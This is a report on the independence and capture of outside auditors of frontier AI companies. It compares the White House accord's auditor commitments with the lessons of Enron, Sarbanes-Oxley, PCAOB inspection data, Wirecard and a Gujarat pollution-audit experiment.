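# Auditor independence, scarce expertise and capture in the assurance of frontier AI companies

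## What an outside audit of an AI company is and what can spoil it

In an outside audit of an AI company, people who do not work for the company examine whether its safety and security measures do what it claims. This report is mainly about the companies that develop the most capable models, called frontier AI companies or labs. An audit provides assurance, which is a judgement that a board, a regulator or a customer can rely on when they cannot check for themselves. Anyone outside the company who gives such a judgement counts as an auditor, regardless of who pays them.

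In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and measure its conduct against the relevant standards. They doubt that publishing more information could replace this. Many of the details are confidential for good reason, since attackers could use them, and most readers could not interpret them. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on an auditor to examine the evidence and report a conclusion they will accept without seeing it themselves.

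### A claim to check

Suppose a lab has built a model stronger than any it sells and keeps it for internal use. The lab tells its board and customers that only staff on a named list can use or copy the model, that a log records every use, and that no executive can switch these controls off unnoticed. Such rules are called access controls.

Outsiders have reason to want the claim confirmed. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to release a model called Mythos, whose ability to find holes in software the company said might lead to a reckoning in cybersecurity. People inside a company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. An executive with secret use of it could break into other organisations' systems, or give it work that would otherwise take hundreds of people, any one of whom might refuse or talk. Small groups seeking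 great power have usually needed many helpers, and a strong enough model removes some of that need. Tests of the company's public products would reveal none of this, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, information security and how a company makes decisions.

To check the claim, an auditor compares the names on the list with the permissions actually in force. She then looks for ways around those permissions, such as a backup copy of the model, an administrator account that nobody closed, or an automated program that runs under its own credentials and takes requests from people who are not on the list. To test the log, she runs some queries herself and sees whether they appear in it. She can also compare the computing time the model used with the time recorded in the log.

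The promise about executives is harder to check, because no sample of past events can establish that an executive *could not* do something. The auditor has to work out who has the authority to change the controls, then stage a drill in which an executive tries to change them, and see whether the alarm reaches somebody who does not report to that executive. This is also awkward, because the executives whom the control restrains may well be the ones who sign the auditor's contract.

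Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor who today vouches for the executives as firmly as for the list is probably overclaiming.

Suppose the lab's claim is false because an old administrator account still works and would let a vice-president copy the model without being logged. Whether the board learns of the account depends on which auditor the lab hired.

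### Who the auditors are

Nonprofit evaluators specialize in testing models and judging their risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two that work with the company, METR and SecureBio. It announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access as "embedded" evaluators. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Accounting, consulting and security firms have long experience with permissions, logs and internal controls, but much less with the models themselves. Anthropic has hired one of these firms as well. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a programme, led by Accenture's AI business Faculty, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

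Government institutes make up the rest. The American one is CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing. CGTN reported agreements that let the government evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Newsday reported that a later executive order allows federal agencies to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. Reviews tied to public release may not cover models that a lab keeps to itself.

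Auditors can also be sorted by their ties to the company rather than by their trade. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders with no obligations to it, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. The paper compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Governments were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and people outside the company could be harmed.

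Stein and colleagues conclude from this that governments should take a direct part in the deepest tests of AI models, while private firms under public oversight could handle security and governance audits more efficiently. A private firm would then audit the access-control claim. But that claim also seems to meet all four of their conditions for public involvement, so "security audit" may be too coarse a category to settle who should audit it. Their study describes who audits what, but does not measure which regimes caught more faults.

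### The White House accord

For American labs, hiring an outside auditor became a public commitment on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, for whose AI business, xAI, Elon Musk signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

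- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls operate;
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to sum up the accord's terms.

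The dates were set later. On 3 December the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline to finish. The description of their job has changed slightly too. In September the auditor was to assess whether controls work, and in December to "monitor model safety", which a company could satisfy by having its models tested without any review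 of its permissions.

The larger gap is that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, so her remedies deserve some caution, but the gap she describes is easy to confirm with a real case.

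Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, and Accenture also has the largest business deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic itself said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions for independence is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition, and nothing reported about the deal rules out such business.

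The controls that Mascellino lists concern what models do, including their capabilities, their alignment and whether they get into systems they should not. They don't cover which staff may use a model, another omission that a board concerned about secret use by insiders should notice. A lab could hire its auditor on time and receive a clean report without the old administrator account ever being in scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cautions that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and a clean report that left out staff access would be an example.

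### Finding the fault and reporting it

What makes one auditor better than another? The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave a widely used answer in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both find a fault in the client's system and report it. Written out:

audit quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports it, once found)

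The figures below are invented to show how the product behaves. One auditor knows AI systems well but depends on the lab for her income. Another is a generalist who has no ties to the lab and only a moderate grasp of how it stores and runs its models.

| Auditor | Finds the fault | Reports it, once found | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but dependent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Independent generalist | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
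| Skilled and independent | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The dependent expert and the generalist are almost equally bad, and their records look the same from outside, but they fail for opposite reasons. If a hundred labs each have a forgotten administrator account, the expert finds eighty of the accounts but reports only forty, while the generalist finds forty and reports thirty-eight.

The dependent expert and the generalist need different improvements. Raising the expert's chance of reporting by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the quality of her audit, while raising her skill by 0.1 adds only 0.05. For the generalist, raising skill by 0.1 adds 0.095, while raising the chance of reporting to 1 would add only 0.02. A board that responds to every doubt about its auditor by adding an independence rule may be trying to raise a chance of reporting that is already high.

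A clean report from the dependent expert should be only modestly reassuring, even though the audit may be expensive. Suppose the board puts the chance that a fault of this kind exists at 50%, and neither auditor ever reports a fault that is not there. A clean report from the dependent expert lowers that chance to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or about 38%. A clean report from the auditor who is both skilled and independent would lower it to about 19%.

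Three threats to an audit each lower one factor in this product. *Payment* by the lab lowers the chance of reporting, because an unwelcome finding may lose the auditor the next contract. The *prospect of a job* at the lab also lowers the chance of reporting, because it can influence the individual auditor even where her firm would happily lose the client. *Scarce expertise* lowers the chance of finding anything. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after auditing Enron, had plenty of skilled accountants, so skill alone is not enough.

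A lack of independence can reduce an auditor's chance of finding a fault as well as the chance of reporting it. An auditor who would rather not report a fault can avoid finding it by accepting a narrow scope or choosing a gentler test. Scarce expertise can also weaken independence. If few people understand how a frontier lab runs its models, many of them will have worked at a lab or hope to, so a board that insists on skill will tend to appoint people with ties to the labs.

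### Independence, bias and capture

Independence means freedom from ties that could bias an auditor's judgement, and accountants use the word in two senses. An auditor is independent *in fact* if nothing biases her judgement, and independent *in appearance* if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect bias. She can have one kind of independence without the other. An auditor whose brother works at the lab may still report the administrator account, while another with no visible ties may leave it out because she hopes the lab will hire her.

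The appearance of independence matters because nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, so readers have to judge by the ties they can see. DeAngelo's definition refers to quality as the market assesses it. By that definition, the auditor with the brother has a problem even if she is honest, because her honesty doesn't help customers who discount her report. Independence rules therefore mostly forbid visible ties. This shuts out some honest people, which could be a serious drawback in a field this small.

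A tie can also distort an audit through deliberate favour or unconscious bias. Deliberate favour occurs when the dependent expert finds the account, sees that it is serious, and leaves it out to keep the client. With unconscious bias, she may sincerely believe that the vice-president has probably forgotten the password, that some other control would likely catch the copying, and that "low severity" is the fair rating. Yet she would have rated the same account higher at a company that was not paying her. Loose rules make this bias more likely, and in AI they are very loose. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

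Fines and the threat of exposure can deter an auditor who knows she is hiding something, but they do much less to deter one who thinks her rating is correct. For her, a surer safeguard is to remove the tie that may bias her, or to have someone without that tie rate the same evidence.

Capture is the gradual process by which an auditor or overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it checks. It can result from money or from close contact with the people being checked. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law whom Krywko interviewed, called the plan to seat evaluators among a lab's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Public bodies are also at risk, particularly if they recruit from the labs and lose staff back to them. Proposals to license auditors face the same problem, since labs could capture the licensing body too.

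## What Arthur Andersen's collapse changed and how audits have fared since

Enron, an energy company that had become a trader of gas and power contracts, ranked as the seventh largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen audited its accounts, and in 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen took in around $9 billion a year worldwide, so losing Enron would have cost the firm less than 1% of its revenue. The loss would have hurt David Duncan, the Houston partner who ran the account, far more. In practice, he decided what the audit team would accept.

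### Andersen's experts objected and lost

Much of the trouble came from deals between Enron and investment funds that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran. Enron and one of these funds created vehicles called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. The Raptors' ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares, so the protection would fail just when the company was in difficulty. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), produced by a committee of Enron's board, concluded that such deals had raised reported earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

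Andersen had in-house specialists who understood all this, the Professional Standards Group, and audit teams could take hard questions to them. One of the specialists, Carl Bass, kept objecting to Enron's accounting. Fox News' *Andersen partner Duncan pushed the rules* reports his testimony that in 1999 he lost his role auditing an Enron subsidiary because Enron found him "too rule-oriented". In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to show on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. Then two of the Raptors ran up losses, and Enron proposed to cover those losses from the healthier Raptors. Bass and a colleague concluded that Enron still had to report each vehicle separately, but Duncan's team went ahead against their advice.

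Enron complained about Bass, and in March 2001 the standards group took him off Enron matters. Congress later released an Andersen executive's handwritten notes, including one that read "Client sees need to replace Carl" (Fox News, *Andersen whistleblower was removed*).

Other checks inside the firm also failed. In February 2001 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed how its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. An internal e-mail that month suggested worries about how Enron disclosed the Fastow partnerships, yet a week later an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure and would approve it. Andersen also had another partner, Michael Lowther, review the audit team's conclusions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later found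 that Lowther had agreed to faulty conclusions and that Andersen's audit report was false in every year the SEC examined.

CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) recorded that Andersen dismissed the Powers findings as a "self-review" meant to shift blame from Enron's directors. The objection had some merit, because Herbert Winokur, one of the three people who wrote the Powers report, had chaired the finance committee of Enron's board. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had subpoena powers and more than a million pages of documents, also faulted Andersen's position. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that the board had let Andersen do consulting and internal audit work (the company's own checking of its books) while also serving as the outside auditor. The senators blamed the directors too, because Andersen had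 briefed them on some of the high-risk accounting and they had knowingly allowed it.

The Texas licensing board stripped Bass and another former Andersen partner of their licences after deciding that their own work on the audits had broken professional standards. The two were still fighting that decision nearly a decade after the collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

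Of the three threats to an audit, payment was plainly present at Andersen, and so was the prospect of a job with the client. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and other Enron managers had come from Andersen, though the evidence that this swayed anyone on the audit is circumstantial. Expertise was not scarce. In DeAngelo's terms, the chance of finding the faults was high, since Andersen's specialists had found several of them, but the chance of reporting them was low, because the partner who answered to the client could ignore the specialists' advice. A board appointing an AI auditor might therefore ask who settles disagreements between the firm's technical experts and the person who manages the account.

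### The shredding and the end of the firm

Andersen collapsed because it destroyed documents. On 10 October 2001, as Enron's troubles were becoming public, Michael Odom, a Houston partner, took staff through the firm's policy on which papers to keep and destroy. Two days later Nancy Temple, a lawyer at the firm, e-mailed Odom a reminder of the policy. Bass testified that he had not taken Odom's talk as an order to shred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*. But staff destroyed thousands of Enron documents. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* notes that the firm knew the SEC would soon investigate and would want the papers.

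Andersen disclosed the destruction voluntarily, which earned it some credit at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002). Enron's board dismissed Andersen on 17 January 2002. In March prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice, and clients began to leave before the trial started. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Its closure put 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

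Three years later, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong. Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the firm no longer existed by then, so the ruling could not revive it.

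The criminal case concerned the destruction of documents, so no jury ever ruled on the audits. The penalty fell mostly on Andersen employees who had never worked on the Enron account. It also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, which has given regulators good reason to hesitate before closing another. Only a handful of organisations can audit frontier AI companies, so the threat of closing one may never be very credible.

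### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

President Bush signed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* on 30 July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Some people ranked it with the laws that followed the crash of 1929, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002). The act's main rules on auditors match particular failures at Enron.

| Section | Rule | Failure it answers |
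|---|---|---|
| 101–109 | A new public overseer, the PCAOB, registers, inspects and disciplines auditors of public companies; a levy on those companies funds it | Accountants had largely policed themselves |
| 201 | An auditor may not sell the client certain other services, including bookkeeping, system design, valuation, internal audit and management work | Andersen did consulting and internal audit work for the company it audited |
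| 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the account after five years | Duncan and his client had grown close, and the reviewing partner went along |
| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year | Enron had recruited senior finance staff from Andersen |
| 301 | An independent audit committee of the board hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Enron's managers could put pressure on Andersen directly |
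| 303 | Officers and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading | Enron's managers got an objector removed |

Some of these would have made more difference at Enron than others. The ban on other services covers the kind of work that earned Andersen the $27 million, although a firm may still sell its client tax advice if the audit committee approves. The ban on coercion also fits the case closely. When the SEC wrote the detailed rule under section 303, one of its examples of improper influence was trying to have a partner removed from an audit because the partner objects to the company's accounting, which is close to what happened to Bass.

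The limits on individuals would have done less. Duncan had led the Enron audit only since 1997, so a five-year limit would hardly have applied to him before the collapse. Causey had left Andersen about ten years before the collapse, so a one-year cooling-off period would not have stopped Andersen from auditing the books he kept.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the board's audit committee, rather than executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. This helps only if the directors want to hear bad news. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by Robert Jaedicke, a former professor of accounting. But the Senate subcommittee found that financial ties between Enron and certain directors had compromised the independence of the board as a whole.

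The deepest change was probably in who oversaw auditors. Before 2002, the large firms reviewed one another under a scheme run by the profession. Now the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms, every year if they have more than 100 public-company clients and at least every three years otherwise. Firms have no say in which audits its inspectors reopen. The PCAOB is funded by a levy on public companies, so no company can punish a tough inspector by taking its business elsewhere.

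Congress did not extend that idea to the audit itself. The audited company still pays its auditor, and can still replace it.

### Restatements and inspection results

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It usually means the auditor missed something the first time. The research firm Audit Analytics counted roughly 1,800 restatements by American public companies in 2006, the peak, and fewer than 500 in 2020. The number jumped in 2021, when SEC staff questioned how hundreds of newly listed shell companies had accounted for certain share options, and then fell back.

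The later fall in restatements could come from better accounts or from less searching for errors, and we can't tell which from the count alone. A restatement requires somebody to find an error and admit it. Companies made more restatements in the first years after the Act, just as auditors began testing financial controls under section 404, and the auditors may well have been catching old mistakes.

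PCAOB inspections examine the audit work more directly. Inspectors review parts of an audit to check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support the opinion it signed. If it did not, they record a Part I.A deficiency. The table shows the share of inspected audits with at least one such deficiency. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market.

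| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The Big Four's rates up to 2023 come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024), and the newest rates come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

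A deficient audit does not mean the accounts are false. An auditor who never checks the warehouse has done a deficient audit even if all the stock is there. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses this point, which is in the interest of the audit industry the Center represents. It reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. That result is more reassuring about the companies' accounts than about the auditors, since most companies' accounts would be roughly right even with a careless auditor.

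The rates are also a poor measure of independence. The PCAOB lists possible breaches of the independence rules separately, in Part I.C, which the headline rate excludes. A Part I.A deficiency concerns whether the auditor did enough work to find a fault, not whether she would have reported one. An auditor at a firm with a 5% rate could still behave as Duncan did when his team disregarded the specialists' advice.

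Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so the rates probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient. They also pick some at random, and among those the rate was 19% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2023. These rates are lower than the overall ones, but they doubled in two years, so the choice of riskier audits cannot be the only reason for the rise. PCAOB staff thought the pandemic had contributed, and firms told them that new recruits had missed in-person training. When the rates fell in 2024, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) credited more on-site work, better training and closer supervision. These explanations are mostly about skill, and the main independence rules hardly changed over the years in which the Big Four's rate more than doubled and then fell by more than two-thirds.

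The rate also varies widely between firms. Of eight medium-sized firms the PCAOB inspected in 2023, one had a rate of 7% and another 100%. Someone choosing an auditor learns more from a firm's own record than from the average for the profession.

### Doubts about the newest figures

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the steep drop in 2025. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 8% that year, while the earlier trend would have put it between 14% and 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000, but his calculation doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose to review.

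Kramer suspects interference in the PCAOB's oversight of audit firms. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members since early 2025, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private before the PCAOB publishes them. The four firms' reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer thinks the most likely reason is that some firms got findings removed. He adds that the PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and that neither body has said whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm. He has no direct evidence of interference and admits that he is speculating.

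There are other explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Smaller American firms, which have much less political influence, also improved sharply. At foreign members of the big accounting networks, which the PCAOB also inspects, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which would be surprising if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. Yet regulators elsewhere did not see a similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that IFIAR, their international forum, found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

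This evidence doesn't show whether the audits got better or the inspections got weaker. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their audit firms which findings in the draft inspection report were missing from the published version, and why. The law allows a firm to show its clients' audit committees what the draft contained.

### Wirecard

The worst recent audit failure happened in Germany. Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main share index, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

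Writing to a bank to confirm that a client has money there is a basic step in an audit. According to the Financial Times, which had published doubts about Wirecard for years, EY's team went three years without getting that confirmation from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash. The team relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients. The regulator's head had already lost his job for buying and selling Wirecard shares while his staff were looking into EY's work.

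American law did not govern Wirecard's audit, so the case does not test Sarbanes-Oxley. But European rules also limited consulting fees and the length of an auditor's appointment, and EY had staff who knew how to request confirmation from a bank. The team may have been careless, or long familiarity with the client may have made an awkward request feel unnecessary, and outsiders cannot tell which.

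An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she wants to know who can copy a lab's strongest model, and the lab sends her a spreadsheet of permissions. That spreadsheet is about as unreliable as Wirecard's screenshots. She needs to read the permissions from the system itself, using an account that the lab's managers do not control.

### Why the record cannot show what the Act achieved

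The PCAOB did not exist before the Act, so nobody has comparable inspection results from Andersen's time. It is unclear whether a rate of 8% or 26% is better than the rate in 2000, or by how much.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of any one change because so many came at once. Within a few years, American companies and auditors faced the ban on consulting, the limit on partners' terms, new tests of internal controls, longer prison sentences for fraud and a new inspector. They had also just seen a firm as large as Andersen collapse, which may have frightened auditors more than anything in the Act. Most of these changes reached public companies at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group to compare them with. Researchers can sometimes find such a group when they study a single safeguard, such as limits on non-audit fees, rotation, rules on staff moves or inspection, and these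 studies are better evidence than the national totals.

Serious audit failures continued after strict independence rules came in. Although auditing is a mature profession with a full-time inspector, between a quarter and a half of inspected audits lacked sufficient evidence in most recent years.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI companies, like companies that have their accounts audited, choose and pay their own auditors. The White House accord follows the outline of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, but its four layers do not include a body to oversee the auditors, which was the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that depended least on companies' goodwill.

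The closest thing in accounting to an audit of access controls is the test of financial controls under section 404. An auditor might check whether a manager who is supposed to review large payments does so closely enough to catch a wrong one. In 2024, after accountants had been doing this kind of check for about twenty years, PCAOB staff described it as a continuing challenge for many firms. Checking whether anyone at a lab properly reviews the log of a powerful model is the same kind of task, on less familiar systems.

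Accounting also had agreed standards. Bass could tell Duncan that Enron's plan broke a rule, and an inspector can call an audit deficient because a standard describes what evidence is sufficient. Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so if an auditor rates a forgotten administrator account as serious and the lab rates it as minor, they have little basis for settling the disagreement. Standards would not solve everything, since Enron's accountants were skilled at designing deals to satisfy the letter of the rules. The Senate subcommittee cites an appeals court, which said that following the rules is not conclusive and that the critical test is whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture. A board could ask an AI auditor for a similar overall judgement in addition to a checklist.

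Financial auditing is a much larger field than frontier AI assurance. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 audit firms and reviewed more than 800 audits. When Andersen closed, its clients found other auditors within months. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, so a lab that lost its evaluator might struggle to replace it. The small number of AI companies also makes audit performance hard to measure. With six companies under audit, one bad audit changes the deficiency rate by 17 percentage points.

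The law also gives financial auditors some power to resist their clients. The Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* explains that a company selling shares to the American public must file audited accounts when it registers and every year afterwards. An accountant can therefore do a client serious harm by refusing to sign. An AI auditor has no such power, because the lab can carry on without her signature, though its reputation will suffer somewhat if her refusal becomes public.

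False accounts also tend to come to light eventually, because the money runs out. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed that way, and investigators could then see what the auditors had missed. If an executive secretly uses a model, there may be nothing missing for anyone to notice, so a poor audit of access controls could go undiscovered for much longer, perhaps forever.

Among smaller firms outside the global networks that the PCAOB inspected for the first time, 76% of the audits it reviewed in 2022 were deficient, as were about 96% in 2023. These firms differ from Accenture or METR in many ways, and the percentages are not a forecast for AI assurance. But the results are still rather worrying, because the firms had written standards, licensed staff and a legal duty to do the work properly.

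## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

When an auditor finds the forgotten administrator account, her contract affects what she does next. If she reports it, the lab may drop her. If she leaves it out, she keeps the client but risks a scandal later. On money alone, silence pays when

chance of dismissal × future profit from the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lab brings her firm a profit of $2 million a year and would otherwise stay for another five years, so the firm has $10 million to lose. If there is a 60% chance that the lab would dismiss the firm over this finding, reporting it costs an expected $6 million. If there is a 10% chance that the omission comes to light, and exposure would cost $30 million in lawsuits and lost clients, silence costs an expected $3 million, so the firm is better off financially if it stays silent.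 If the chance of exposure were 25%, silence would cost an expected $7.5 million and reporting would be cheaper.

The two sides balance if the chance of exposure rises to 20%, or if it stays at 10% and the chance of dismissal falls from 60% to 30%. A board or legislator can try to change either probability, but for access controls, reducing the chance of dismissal looks more promising because secret use of a model may never be discovered. If the chance of exposure were only 2%, the penalty would have to reach $300 million to match the $6 million at stake, and a small evaluator does not have that much to lose. Taking away the lab's power to dismiss the evaluator helps even if nobody would ever have discovered the omission.

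As at Andersen, the partner in charge may gain by staying silent even when her firm does not. If she spoke up, she would lose the account at once, whereas a scandal would hurt the firm years later, perhaps after she had left. A lab can also withhold access to its future models, which even a nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee from the lab stands to lose. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators' need for the lab's cooperation may put implicit pressure on them to avoid unwelcome findings.

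### Bias towards whoever does the hiring

The calculation leaves out unconscious bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process the paper calls moral seduction.

Three of the same researchers tested for this bias in the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors whom one of the Big Four had recently hired from Arthur Andersen. Each auditor read the same five invented cases, in which a company proposed aggressive accounting that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. Half were told that the company had hired them as its outside auditor, and half that they were working for an investor considering putting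 money into it. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, against 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is striking because nobody's fee was at stake and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put everyone on guard.

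The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers, who were not auditors, in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a company, another the seller, and each had an adviser. All four read the same information. After advising their own side, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it came close to the estimate of a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

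Some advisers in that experiment earned a flat fee, some earned a share of their side's gains, and some could hope for future business from their client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the bias in their private estimates. In the third experiment, every adviser earned a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients, from never having met them to having chatted with them about hobbies. This made no significant difference either, and the gap between the two sides remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

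These last two experiments had only 56 advisers each, split into six groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or closeness. The advisers also started out as advocates, and an auditor should not, so the results apply best to an auditor who has helped the lab design or defend its controls. Still, the results suggest that a flat fee will not make an auditor neutral if the lab picks her and she thinks of it as her client. They also give a board little reason to rely on an auditor's sincere statement that the relationship has not affected her.

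### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly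 at a typical textile factory, and some auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
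- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

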